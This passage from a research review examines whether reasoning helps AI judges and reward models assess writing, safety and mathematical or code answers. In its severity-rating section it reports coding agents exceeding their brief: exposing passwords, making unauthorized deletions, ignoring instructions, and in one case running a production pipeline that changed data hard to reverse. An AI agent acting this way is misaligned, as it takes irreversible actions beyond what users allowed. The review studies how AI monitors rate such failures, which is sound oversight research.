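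Ying and colleagues also tested seven reward models. Four output only a score, and these averaged 52.7% across both languages. The other three are RM-R1 models, trained to reason before choosing. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, far above every off-the-shelf judge. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging writing may require intermediate reasoning.

This compares the average score of four models with the score of the best of three other models in its better language. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is the same size and also reasons, but it scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese.

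Both models reason, so reasoning alone can't explain the 25-point gap. Their training helps to explain it. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained both by reinforcement learning on preference pairs, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. The Qwen version started as a chat model and, before the reinforcement learning, learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The DeepSeek version started as a reasoning model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and skipped the imitation stage.

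When the stronger models wrote those judgments, they were told which reply was labeled better and only had to justify the label. The Qwen version therefore learned its preferences from the data, and o3's weak record as a judge of writing mattered less.

The starting model seems to matter in a consistent way. RM-Bench is largely mathematics and code, while RMB, another benchmark for reward models, covers preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness:

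| Size | Started as | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | chat model | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| 7B | reasoning model | 72.4% | 55.1% |
| 14B | chat model | 76.1% | 69.2% |
| 14B | reasoning model | 81.5% | 68.5% |
| 32B | chat model | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| 32B | reasoning model | 83.9% | 69.8% |

At every size, the version that started as a reasoning model did better on RM-Bench and worse on RMB. Of the two 7B models, the one that started as a reasoning model also scored worse on writing.

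RM-R1's success could come from its preference training rather than its reasoning. To test this, Chen, Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter chat model on the same preferences to give only the answer, then compared it with the reasoning version on other benchmarks. On RewardBench, the untrained model scored 85.8%, the answer-only version 90.9% and the reasoning version 91.4%, so the preferences alone produced about nine-tenths of the gain. But on RMB, the reasoning version led the answer-only one by seven points. Reasoning can evidently help a judge that has also learned people's preferences, at least on some kinds of task.

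Preference training is not always enough either. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four reward models that only give a score, comes from the team that assembled much of RM-R1's preference data, but it scored 53.1% on the English writing pairs. If RM-R1's score of 81.8% is right, this is the best evidence that reasoning is needed.

There are reasons to doubt that score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report only 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on WritingPreferenceBench, well below both of the original figures. *Beyond Correctness* also shows other signs of error. It lists identical English scores for two unrelated reward models in seven of the eight genres, and its text gives the best Chinese score for a reasoning reward model as 64.5%, while its table gives 73.3%. If the 59.8% figure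 is right, RM-R1 judges writing about as well as Claude 4 Opus, which was not trained for judging.

Xu and colleagues trained a judge in two parts, one that writes criteria for each request and one that applies them. It scored 63.2%, the best of the judges they compared. That is below Doubao-1.5-Pro's scores for English and close to its score for Chinese.

Training on preferences about writing itself may help more. *LitBench* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on preferences between stories, agreed with people 78% of the time without writing any reasons. A judge trained to answer in words did almost as well, but adding a chain of thought lowered its accuracy to 72%. The labels come from Reddit upvotes, which also depend on popularity and timing, as Ying and colleagues point out, so part of the 78% may come from predicting votes rather than recognizing good writing.

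*RMGAP* (2026) also found that reward models that write out their verdicts did worse on writing tasks than on reasoning tasks. One such model got 65.7% on reasoning and 62.4% on writing, while a model that only gives a score got 65.9% on reasoning and 67.7% on writing. The writing replies were the longest in the benchmark, so length may be part of the cause. Together, these results make it unlikely that a judge needs to reason to recognize good writing. Training on relevant preferences looks more important, but no study has varied the training and the reasoning separately on the same writing pairs.

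*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that overstates the benefit of training. It used 48 stories that experts had judged on questions such as whether the ideas were original. GPT-5, a reasoning model, saw one example of an expert's judgments before judging as that expert would. Its verdicts correlated with the experts' at 0.24, and it answered yes in only 26% of the cases where the expert had. Small Qwen models trained for the task reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.61, but they also received a signal derived from the expert's written explanation of the verdict they had to predict. When the researchers trained the same models without that signal and tested them on a new question, the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.25, at best about the same as GPT-5's.

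### Stories that judges like more than readers do

Judges may also favor the way certain models write. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests this with 60 pairs of short stories based on 20 premises. In each pair, a reasoning model wrote one story and a chat model wrote the other. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. An automatic judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity.

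| Pairing (20 pairs each) | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it | Its average lead in the judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 | 0.52 points |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 | 0.50 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 | 0.21 points |

The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. Any two readers made the same overall choice only 52% of the time, so there was little shared preference for the judge to match. But this disagreement doesn't justify the judge's nearly unanimous verdict in the other direction for the DeepSeek pairs.

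The judge's preference looks stronger in pairwise comparisons than in average scores. R1's stories scored only a fifth of a point higher on average, but the lead was so consistent that they won 19 times out of 20. When texts are close in quality, a small, steady bias can decide almost every comparison. The researchers had chosen this judge because its scores correlated at 0.65 with human ratings of 97 older stories. Those stories varied much more in quality, and the correlation did not reveal the bias.

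The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70 with average sentence length) and slightly higher scores on most qualities to stories with a more uniform vocabulary. The reasoning models' stories had both features. Readers also tended to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter (−0.59), so these correlations don't establish that the judge was scoring style instead of depth. Sentence length also can't explain the DeepSeek result, because the stories in those pairs had sentences of about the same length.

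The study shows a bias toward prose written by reasoning models, but it doesn't establish that reasoning judges share that bias. Its judge combined two Llama chat models with Qwen3.5-397B, and only one of its five configurations asked for step-by-step reasoning. In a rough comparison, Llama 3.1 70B favored the reasoning model's prose 90% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 78% with it, counting each tie as half. Some of the drop came from extra ties. On the older stories, reasoning brought Llama's scores for narrative complexity closer to people's ratings but made its scores for the other four qualities slightly worse. That test had fewer than 80 stories, so these differences may be noise.

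A judge can favor machine-written stories without reasoning before it scores them. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses ratings from 115 people for 100 human-written stories and 100 stories by models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model prompted to give a score and then a brief justification.

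People rated human-written and machine-written stories about equally for creativity, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge model gave the human-written stories an average of 4.90 and every machine-written story a 5. It rated the machine-written stories higher on all 11 qualities in the study, although it had written none of those stories.

The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories. The rank correlation between its scores and people's ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, so noise in those ratings probably lowered the correlations. More ratings would not help with the machine-written stories, because the judge gave all of them the top score for creativity and so could not pick out the most creative one.

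## Judging safety and harm

A safety judge often has a written policy that defines harm, whereas no written standard settles whether a story is good. The policy can settle clear cases, so they are nearly checkable, but borderline cases depend on context and values. Thinking usually changes the accuracy of off-the-shelf safety judges very little, but it can make them miss far more harmful texts when false alarms have to be rare.

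### What a written policy settles

Calling another user a clown breaks the rules of a shopping site that forbids all insults, but not those of an esports chat that forbids only insults about gender. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave judges the rules of four such forums and asked whether comments broke them. One comment said a man called Nick was bad with people because he was a millennial. The esports rules did not forbid prejudice about age, but DeepSeek-R1 still flagged the comment as prejudice. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered that the rules allowed it.

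Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, compare content moderation with programming. Both involve following rules, but there is no "safety compiler" to check the steps of a safety judgment the way a compiler checks code. Judges make mistakes in those steps. In 54% of a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on decisive rules in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of written policies, the model matched surface cues without checking whether the rule applied.

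Applying several policies at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which a judge gets credit for a text only if its verdict is right under every policy it was given. GPT-5 scored 43.2% and a smaller model that OpenAI trained for the task scored 46.3%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

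Policies also differ from one test set to another, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found when comparing datasets and guard models (models trained specially to detect harm). Judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

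People agree about harm fairly often. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), pairs of human annotators gave the same severity score, on a scale of 1 to 5, to 81% of a small sample of reasoning traces. A human and a language-model judge agreed on 85%.

### Judging harm and refusing to help

Deciding whether to refuse a request is a different task from judging whether a text is harmful. A model may recognize a request as harmful and still answer it, and a judge has to label harmful texts that it would never write.

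Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied refusal in four open reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought, before the model had written any visible reasoning. The classifier predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would refuse or comply. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, turning thinking on did not change whether the model usually refused or complied. None of the four models improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three tended to comply more, and gpt-oss-20B tended to refuse more.

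Guard models show a similar pattern when they judge texts. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) finds that writing out reasons leaves their verdicts unchanged. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), sampling a new chain of thought changed only 2.5% of one guard's verdicts on text. But developers trained these guards to give safety verdicts, so an off-the-shelf judge may behave differently.

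### Accuracy with thinking on and off

Thinking gave Qwen3 judges only small gains on the safety categories of RewardBench, and Zhang and colleagues also found some losses. Dong and colleagues found larger losses when judges had to list every violation in a text. Thinking lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 score from 0.83 to 0.68 and GLM-4.5's from 0.83 to 0.78. It also made DeepSeek-V3.1 take about seven times as long to answer.

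The labels may have exaggerated DeepSeek-V3.1's loss from thinking. The model was on the committee of three that wrote most of them, and human experts decided the cases on which all three disagreed. If DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled the texts with thinking off, the test favored that setting. However, GLM-4.5 also did worse with thinking on, and it was not on the committee.

Thinking had mixed effects when the judges had to apply the rules of a particular forum. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average F1 score from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues conclude that thinking can make models worse at following rules, but DeepSeek-V3.1's gain on this task suggests it can also help.

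*AgentAuditor* (2025) includes a sibling comparison on transcripts of AI agents at work. Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B were 75.2% and 76.2% accurate, respectively, on one benchmark, 74.3% and 73.9% on another, 53.2% and 67.1% on a third, and 46.0% and 83.0% on the fourth, AgentHarm.

QwQ-32B scored much higher than Qwen2.5-32B on AgentHarm, but it caught less of the harm. The published scores are consistent with a set of 176 transcripts, 29 of them unsafe. If that was the set, Qwen2.5-32B caught 15 of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 81 safe ones, while QwQ-32B caught 9 and wrongly flagged 10. Whether QwQ-32B is the better judge depends on how much a missed harm matters relative to a false alarm.

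### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Judges are easier to compare when they have the same false positive rate, which is the share of safe texts they wrongly flag. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) holds this rate equal and compares recall, the share of harmful texts that each judge catches.

Chegini and colleagues scored each text by the probability that a judge gave to the verdict "unsafe". By default, a judge flags every text that scores above 0.5. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful texts through. The researchers raised it until the judge flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, then measured recall.

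They tested three unmodified reasoning models on nine sets of user prompts and model replies. They turned thinking off by inserting an empty chain of thought. Each cell gives the average with thinking off and then on:

| Judge | Accuracy at the default threshold | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% | 52.2% → 27.3% | 59.1% → 40.2% |
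| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 39.8% → 16.1% | 55.4% → 37.7% | 62.9% → 49.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.9% → 80.2% | 39.9% → 22.3% | 55.5% → 43.4% | 63.4% → 54.9% |

Thinking barely changed accuracy, but at the 1% limit the judges lost between 44% and 74% of their recall. Thinking lowered recall in 25 of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine test sets). The gap narrows as the limit loosens, but recall is still higher without thinking at 5%.

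To see what this means in practice, suppose a judge screens 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. A 1% limit allows 99 false alarms among the 9,900 safe replies, whether thinking is on or off. At the recall rates above, the judges would catch this many of the 100 harmful replies:

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 8 |
| K2-Think | 40 | 16 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | 22 |

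Someone checking QwQ-32B's flags would read 131 replies to find 32 harmful ones with thinking off, and 107 replies to find 8 with thinking on. At its default threshold with thinking on, QwQ-32B would catch 79 harmful replies but also flag about 1,700 safe ones. Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is this rare, because a judge that approved every reply would be right 99% of the time.

The paper's headline figures come from a different kind of judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned to detect harm. Thinking raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered its recall at the 1% false-alarm limit from 40.0% to 13.8%. Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves average accuracy but lowers recall when false alarms must be few.

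Almost all of the accuracy gain for the three unmodified reasoning models came from the paper's other task, deciding whether a supplied text supports an answer. Thinking raised their average accuracy on that task by 2.6 to 4.4 points. QwQ-32B gained 29 points on finance questions and 26 on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Judgments on these questions are much easier to check than most safety verdicts.

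The safety test has a weakness: its prompts asked whether a text was "safe" or "unsafe" without defining either word. The judge had to guess the standard behind each test set, so some of its errors may be disagreements about policy. A written rubric helped a Qwen3 judge on RewardBench's safety category more than thinking did, so defining the words might reduce the loss of recall, but Chegini and colleagues did not test this.

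### Why the errors look certain

The judge scores the text immediately with thinking off, but with thinking on it first writes a chain of thought that usually reaches a conclusion, so the probability it gives to "unsafe" tends to be close to 0 or 1. For the fine-tuned Llama judge, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9 with thinking on, while many fell between 0.3 and 0.7 with thinking off.

Recall falls because some safe texts end up among the top scores. Stretching every score toward 0 or 1 would do no harm if the texts stayed in the right order, because only the threshold would need to change. Suppose one user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and another asks how to poison a neighbor. With thinking off, a judge might score these 0.6 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. If a misreading of "kill" in its chain of thought then raises both scores to 0.99, no threshold can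 flag the second request without also flagging the first.

Chegini and colleagues tracked this process by cutting off the chain of thought after each token and reading the score. For one safe request, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily toward 100%. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers selected texts that the judge ended up flagging, but selection alone doesn't explain why the probability came so close to 100%.

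Liu and colleagues observed the same extreme scores in moderation models that they had trained at Meta, and they describe the problem with a formula:

P(harmful | text) = average over possible chains of P(harmful | text, chain)

If a judge would conclude "harmful" in seven reasoning chains out of ten, its score should be about 0.7, but a single chain yields a score near 0 or 1. Averaging the scores from several chains should therefore help, and it did, slightly. On one task, sampling a single chain instead of always taking the most likely next word raised recall at 90% precision (the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) by 3 points, and averaging over four or more chains mostly raised it by 5. Averaging can't help much if nearly every chain ends in the same wrong verdict.

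The loss of recall also depends on how the user gets the score. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, so a user may have to ask the judge to rate its confidence. When QwQ-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 100, thinking raised its recall at the 1% limit from 10.0% to 15.5%. Both results were below the 30.6% that the same prompt gave with token probabilities and thinking off. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold.

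### Combining the two settings

Chegini and colleagues propose running the judge with thinking on and off and averaging the two scores. If a safe text scores 0.99 with thinking on and 0.3 with it off, the average is about 0.65, which falls below a strict threshold. A harmful text that scores high in both settings still has a high average.

They report the combined safety scores only for ordinary chat models, which they prompted to write out their reasoning in place of a trained thinking mode:

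| Judge | Accuracy: off, on, combined | Recall at 1% false positives: off, on, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0%, 77.7%, 79.0% | 31.8%, 29.5%, 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6%, 78.9%, 79.2% | 33.5%, 21.7%, 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4%, 81.9%, 81.8% | 32.6%, 30.4%, 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5%, 81.8%, 82.2% | 36.1%, 24.1%, 33.0% |

The combined score is usually close to the better of the two settings, and sometimes slightly above it. Chegini and colleagues report combined scores for QwQ-32B only on checking answers against supplied texts. On one set of questions about COVID-19, its recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% with thinking off, 70.6% with it on and 79.2% with the two combined. Combining makes sense there because thinking helps. On safety, thinking barely improved QwQ-32B's accuracy and removed most of its recall, so turning thinking off may work just as well as combining, with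 less computation.

Prompting the judges to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain also recovered some recall. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1% with thinking on. Across the test sets, the judges still did better with thinking off.

### Rating how serious a failure is

Safety judges sometimes have to rate how severe a failure is, which takes more judgment than deciding whether a policy forbids it. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 records of coding agents' work. An AI editor had altered real sessions to include failures such as exposed passwords, unauthorized deletions and ignored instructions. Each model used a written rubric to rate severity from 1 to 10, once with thinking off and once with it set to high.

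The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge puts the sessions in the same order as the reference labels and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Thinking raised it by 0.06 to 0.09 for small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored 0.69 and 0.72 with thinking off. Frontier models' correlations barely changed. Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 0.012, to 0.90, although its ratings moved 0.12 points closer to the reference on the ten-point scale.

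These gains may understate the value of reasoning, because every judge had to write a detailed, structured rationale and typically gave its score only after 60% to 80% of that text. Judges therefore reasoned before scoring even with thinking off, which Apollo Research suggests as a possible reason why thinking added so little. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot turn thinking off completely, so the study probably underestimates their gains from thinking.

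The reference labels also came from models. Several models scored and reviewed each session, knowing which failure the editor had inserted. The researchers refined this process until it matched their own intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Even so, a judge scores well by agreeing with other models, which may share its biases.

Many of the disagreements were about how much a failure mattered. In one session, the user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline, changing data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Opus 4.8 gave it a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7.

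Rank correlation covers the whole scale, so these results don't show whether thinking lowers recall when only the highest ratings trigger an alarm. The reference labels also include only 45 sessions rated 10, the top of the scale.

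## Why reasoning helps on checkable tasks

Thinking adds most to a judge's accuracy on mathematics, code and logic. There are at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Solving: the judge works out its own answer and compares the responses with it | It judges well on problems it can solve, and accepts wrong answers that match its own mistakes |
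| Checking: the judge goes through the given working step by step | It catches false steps even in problems it cannot solve, or when the final answer is right |
| Habits: training on problems with known answers taught the model to test cases and backtrack, and it does the same when judging | Training a model only to solve problems makes it a better judge |
| Resistance to fluent text: thinking weakens the pull of wrong answers that read well | The gain is largest when the wrong answer is polished |
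| General strength: reasoning models are simply better models | The gain disappears when the same model judges with thinking on and off |

Much of the evidence comes from chat models and small reasoning models, and some of it fits several explanations at once.

### Solving the problem first

The simplest way to judge two answers to a mathematics problem is to solve it and see which answer matches. To compare the two skills, Tan and colleagues had four chat models answer the *JudgeBench* questions themselves. Each cell gives the percentage of questions the model solved, then the percentage of pairs it judged correctly:

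| Model | Knowledge | Logic | Mathematics | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 58.9 → 75.0 | 73.8 → 59.5 | 54.6 → 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 → 62.3 | 62.2 → 66.3 | 60.7 → 66.1 | 88.1 → 64.3 | 64.6 → 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 → 55.8 | 63.3 → 54.1 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 66.7 → 50.0 | 57.7 → 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 → 49.4 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 37.5 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 26.2 | 40.3 → 47.1 |

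(The paper prints Llama's solving scores for logic and mathematics in each other's columns. Only the order above gives whole numbers of questions.)

Each model's overall scores for solving and judging are within seven points of each other, and Tan and colleagues conclude that judging a pair is closely tied to solving the problem. The similar scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because two totals can agree even if the model solves one set of questions and judges another set correctly. Tan and colleagues also kept only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, which pulls its solving score toward the middle, whatever its real ability. The other three models' scores are better evidence because their results weren't used to select the questions.

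In mathematics, all four models were more accurate at judging responses than at solving the problems. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that errors in mathematics are fairly easy to identify, but a model could get the same result just by solving each problem and picking the response that matches its answer. Suppose GPT-4o does this and solves 58.9% of the problems correctly. On the other 41.1%, suppose its answer matches neither response, so it has to guess. It would score about 79% if it keeps the same guess in both orders of a pair, and about 69% if it guesses afresh in each order. Its actual score, 75.0%, lies between the two. Solving alone might produce a lower score than these estimates, because GPT-4o also wrote the wrong responses and may repeat the same mistakes.

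On code, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly. GPT-4o wrote a working program for 31 of the 42 problems but identified the working program in only 25 of the pairs. Gemini solved 27 and judged 11 correctly. A judge can compare two numbers quickly, but two correct programs may share almost no lines, so even a judge that has solved the problem still has to trace the programs it is judging. Reasoning models did far better on the same pairs, which suggests they are better at tracing, though Tan and colleagues didn't measure how many of the problems those models could solve.

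The prompt also told every judge to write its own answer first, so the comparison measures how well models judge when told to solve the problem themselves. They might not solve it unprompted.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, compared whether each judge could solve a problem with whether it judged that problem correctly. The judges gave the wrong verdict on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved. When the prompt supplied the correct answer, every judge's accuracy rose to about 95%. Judges are therefore usually right when they have the answer, but a judge that can find it doesn't always do so while judging. Some of the wrong verdicts may be on problems that the judge had solved only by guessing among a few options.

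A related table in the same paper compares how well a chat model and a reasoning model of the same size judge problems that each can solve. In competition mathematics, the chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, misjudged 33.7% of these problems, while the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, misjudged 15.3%. The reasoning model had no such advantage on graduate-level science questions, where the figures were 44.5% and 47.2%, hardly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

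Sun and colleagues also trained a judge with one reward for solving the problem correctly before giving its verdict and another for reaching the right verdict. The share of solvable problems that it misjudged fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict. This is good evidence that solving the problem while judging improves verdicts, although the trained model was no longer off the shelf.

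### When the judge's own answer is wrong

If judges rely on solving the problem themselves, their verdicts should be wrong when their own solutions are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 models and about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model solved the problems, then judged solutions from all the models, one at a time, as correct or incorrect. Judges rejected correct solutions more often on harder problems, but their rate of rejecting wrong solutions had no clear relation to difficulty.

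In one of the problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of them the same color. The bags match if he returns either of those two, so the chance is 2/6, or 1/3. As judge, GPT-4o counted only one of the two balls, somehow got 1/5, and rejected a correct solution.

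On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections included a faulty answer of its own, according to a second model that read its explanations. GPT-4o evidently often tried to solve the problem itself while judging, and this caused many of its wrong rejections. The rest had another cause, unless the second model missed some faulty answers.

A judge that relies on solving the question itself can score below chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every correct response. A wrong response matches the judge's answer half the time, so the judge rejects only half of the wrong responses. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong responses, is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With ten options, a wrong response matches the judge's answer less often, and the same judge would score about 44%.

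Zhou and colleagues found that judges scored below chance on hard logical questions, some of which have three options, and they offer this explanation. They found no such effect on knowledge questions with ten options or on mathematics problems with open answers. This pattern fits the explanation, but they didn't check whether the judges that failed had first solved the problems incorrectly.

In the same tests with thinking on, two Qwen3 judges also accepted correct solutions more often when problems were easier, but unlike the chat models, they caught more errors on easier problems too. One would expect this if thinking makes a judge more likely to use an answer it can find.

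### Judging one's own answers and other models'

A judge that solves the problem again may repeat the solver's mistake, and this is most likely when the judge and the solver are the same model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured how much a judge could improve a solver's results by filtering its answers:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

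If a solver is right 60% of the time, and 80% of the answers that the judge accepts are right, the gain from judging is 20 points. For strong reasoning models such as Qwen3, the gain was minimal when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged a model from its own family, and largest when it judged an unrelated model. Judges also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled what the judge would have written.

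Better solvers were more accurate judges even of their own answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this, because accepting wrong answers lowers accuracy only slightly when most of the answers are right.

These results would be expected if the judge solves the problem itself and compares answers, because when it repeats a mistake it made in the original answer, its new answer will match the one it is judging. But a judge that checks the working line by line could also miss an error that it tends to make itself. The results therefore support choosing a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the answer more clearly than they support either explanation.

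### Checking the given work

On *ProcessBench*, o1-mini found errors in the steps of solutions with correct final answers, so it must have examined the steps, even if it also solved the problems itself.

Lu and colleagues provide another kind of evidence by comparing tasks. A Sudoku grid is hard to fill in but easy to check, because the checker only has to see whether each row, column and box follows the rules. The same is true of 3SAT, a puzzle that involves choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. But checking the product of two matrices usually means doing the multiplication again, and checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

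Judges brought larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than on the other tasks. In Sudoku and 3SAT, the judge can test the answer against the conditions of the problem without solving it or following anyone's working. The step-by-step explanation leaves out this kind of checking, which may also help on equations, where a judge can substitute the proposed solution.

Zhang and colleagues looked at individual verdicts by the same judge with thinking on and off. In one mathematics pair, the key calculation was how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and one of them, 49, contains a second 7:

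⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

With thinking off, the judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, even though that response undercounted the contribution of 49. With thinking on, it did the calculation above, found the undercount and chose correctly. Zhang and colleagues classify this as a case where explicit verification helps. But the judge also solved the problem and stopped favoring the more detailed response, so the example is equally consistent with reasoning helping the judge to solve problems, check responses or resist fluent text.

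Thinking led to a worse verdict on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The response that the benchmark labels correct chose option D. With thinking off, the judge picked that response, partly because it was more detailed. With thinking on, the judge decided the answer was option I and picked the other response. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant considerations. This failure looks more like GPT-4o's mistake about the colored balls, in which the judge relied on its own wrong answer.

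In a third pair, one response said that iron oxide makes Mars look red, and the other said copper oxide. The judge got this right both with and without thinking. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each kind of verdict occurs.

Even a judge that checks every step perfectly can miss a flawed solution. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which tests lightweight automatic checks that run while a model is reasoning, points out that local checks cannot establish whether a solution answers the intended problem, starts from valid premises or follows a sound strategy. A solution that omits one of the possible cases may contain no false calculation. To catch the omission, the judge has to reason about the problem independently, which is part of solving it.

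### Habits learned from solving problems

Reasoning models often check their own work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this self-checking is why a second check by the same model adds so little. It is less clear that the habit makes a model better at judging other models' work.

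Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The models' accuracy at solving problems rose by 35.4 points on average, and they became more useful as judges of unrelated models' answers. However, post-training also taught them to follow instructions, and they could have become better judges just because they could solve more problems.

*JudgeLRM* offers indirect evidence about whether judging benefits from learning to reason. Chen, Hu and colleagues sorted comparisons with human labels into five domains and had a language model rate how much reasoning each judgment needed, from 1 to 10. A rating of 5 or more counted as needing reasoning. They then tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was the original, one had learned to imitate labeled judgments, and one, JudgeLRM-7B, had learned by reinforcement learning to reason before scoring. The last three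 columns give F1 scores:

| Domain | Judgments needing reasoning | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 6.7% | 59.7 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5% | 50.1 | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 44.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 57.2 | 60.8 | 65.0 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 57.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

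Reinforcement learning's lead over imitation grows almost linearly, from zero in the first domain to 4.5 points in the last. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that judging depends heavily on reasoning. But JudgeLRM-7B's gains over the original model, in the same order, are 15.2, 10.1, 16.4, 7.9 and 10.1 points, which don't rise with the need for reasoning. The study therefore shows that imitation tends to help less where judgments need more reasoning, and that reinforcement learning makes up part of the shortfall.

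The ratings of how much reasoning a judgment needs are also doubtful. In one item, two responses offer x = 2 and x = 0 as solutions of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The model that supplied the ratings gave this judgment a 3 and described x = 2 as correct, but substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4. The same model gave a 7 to a comparison of two sets of study notes on American history, one of which mostly repeated itself.

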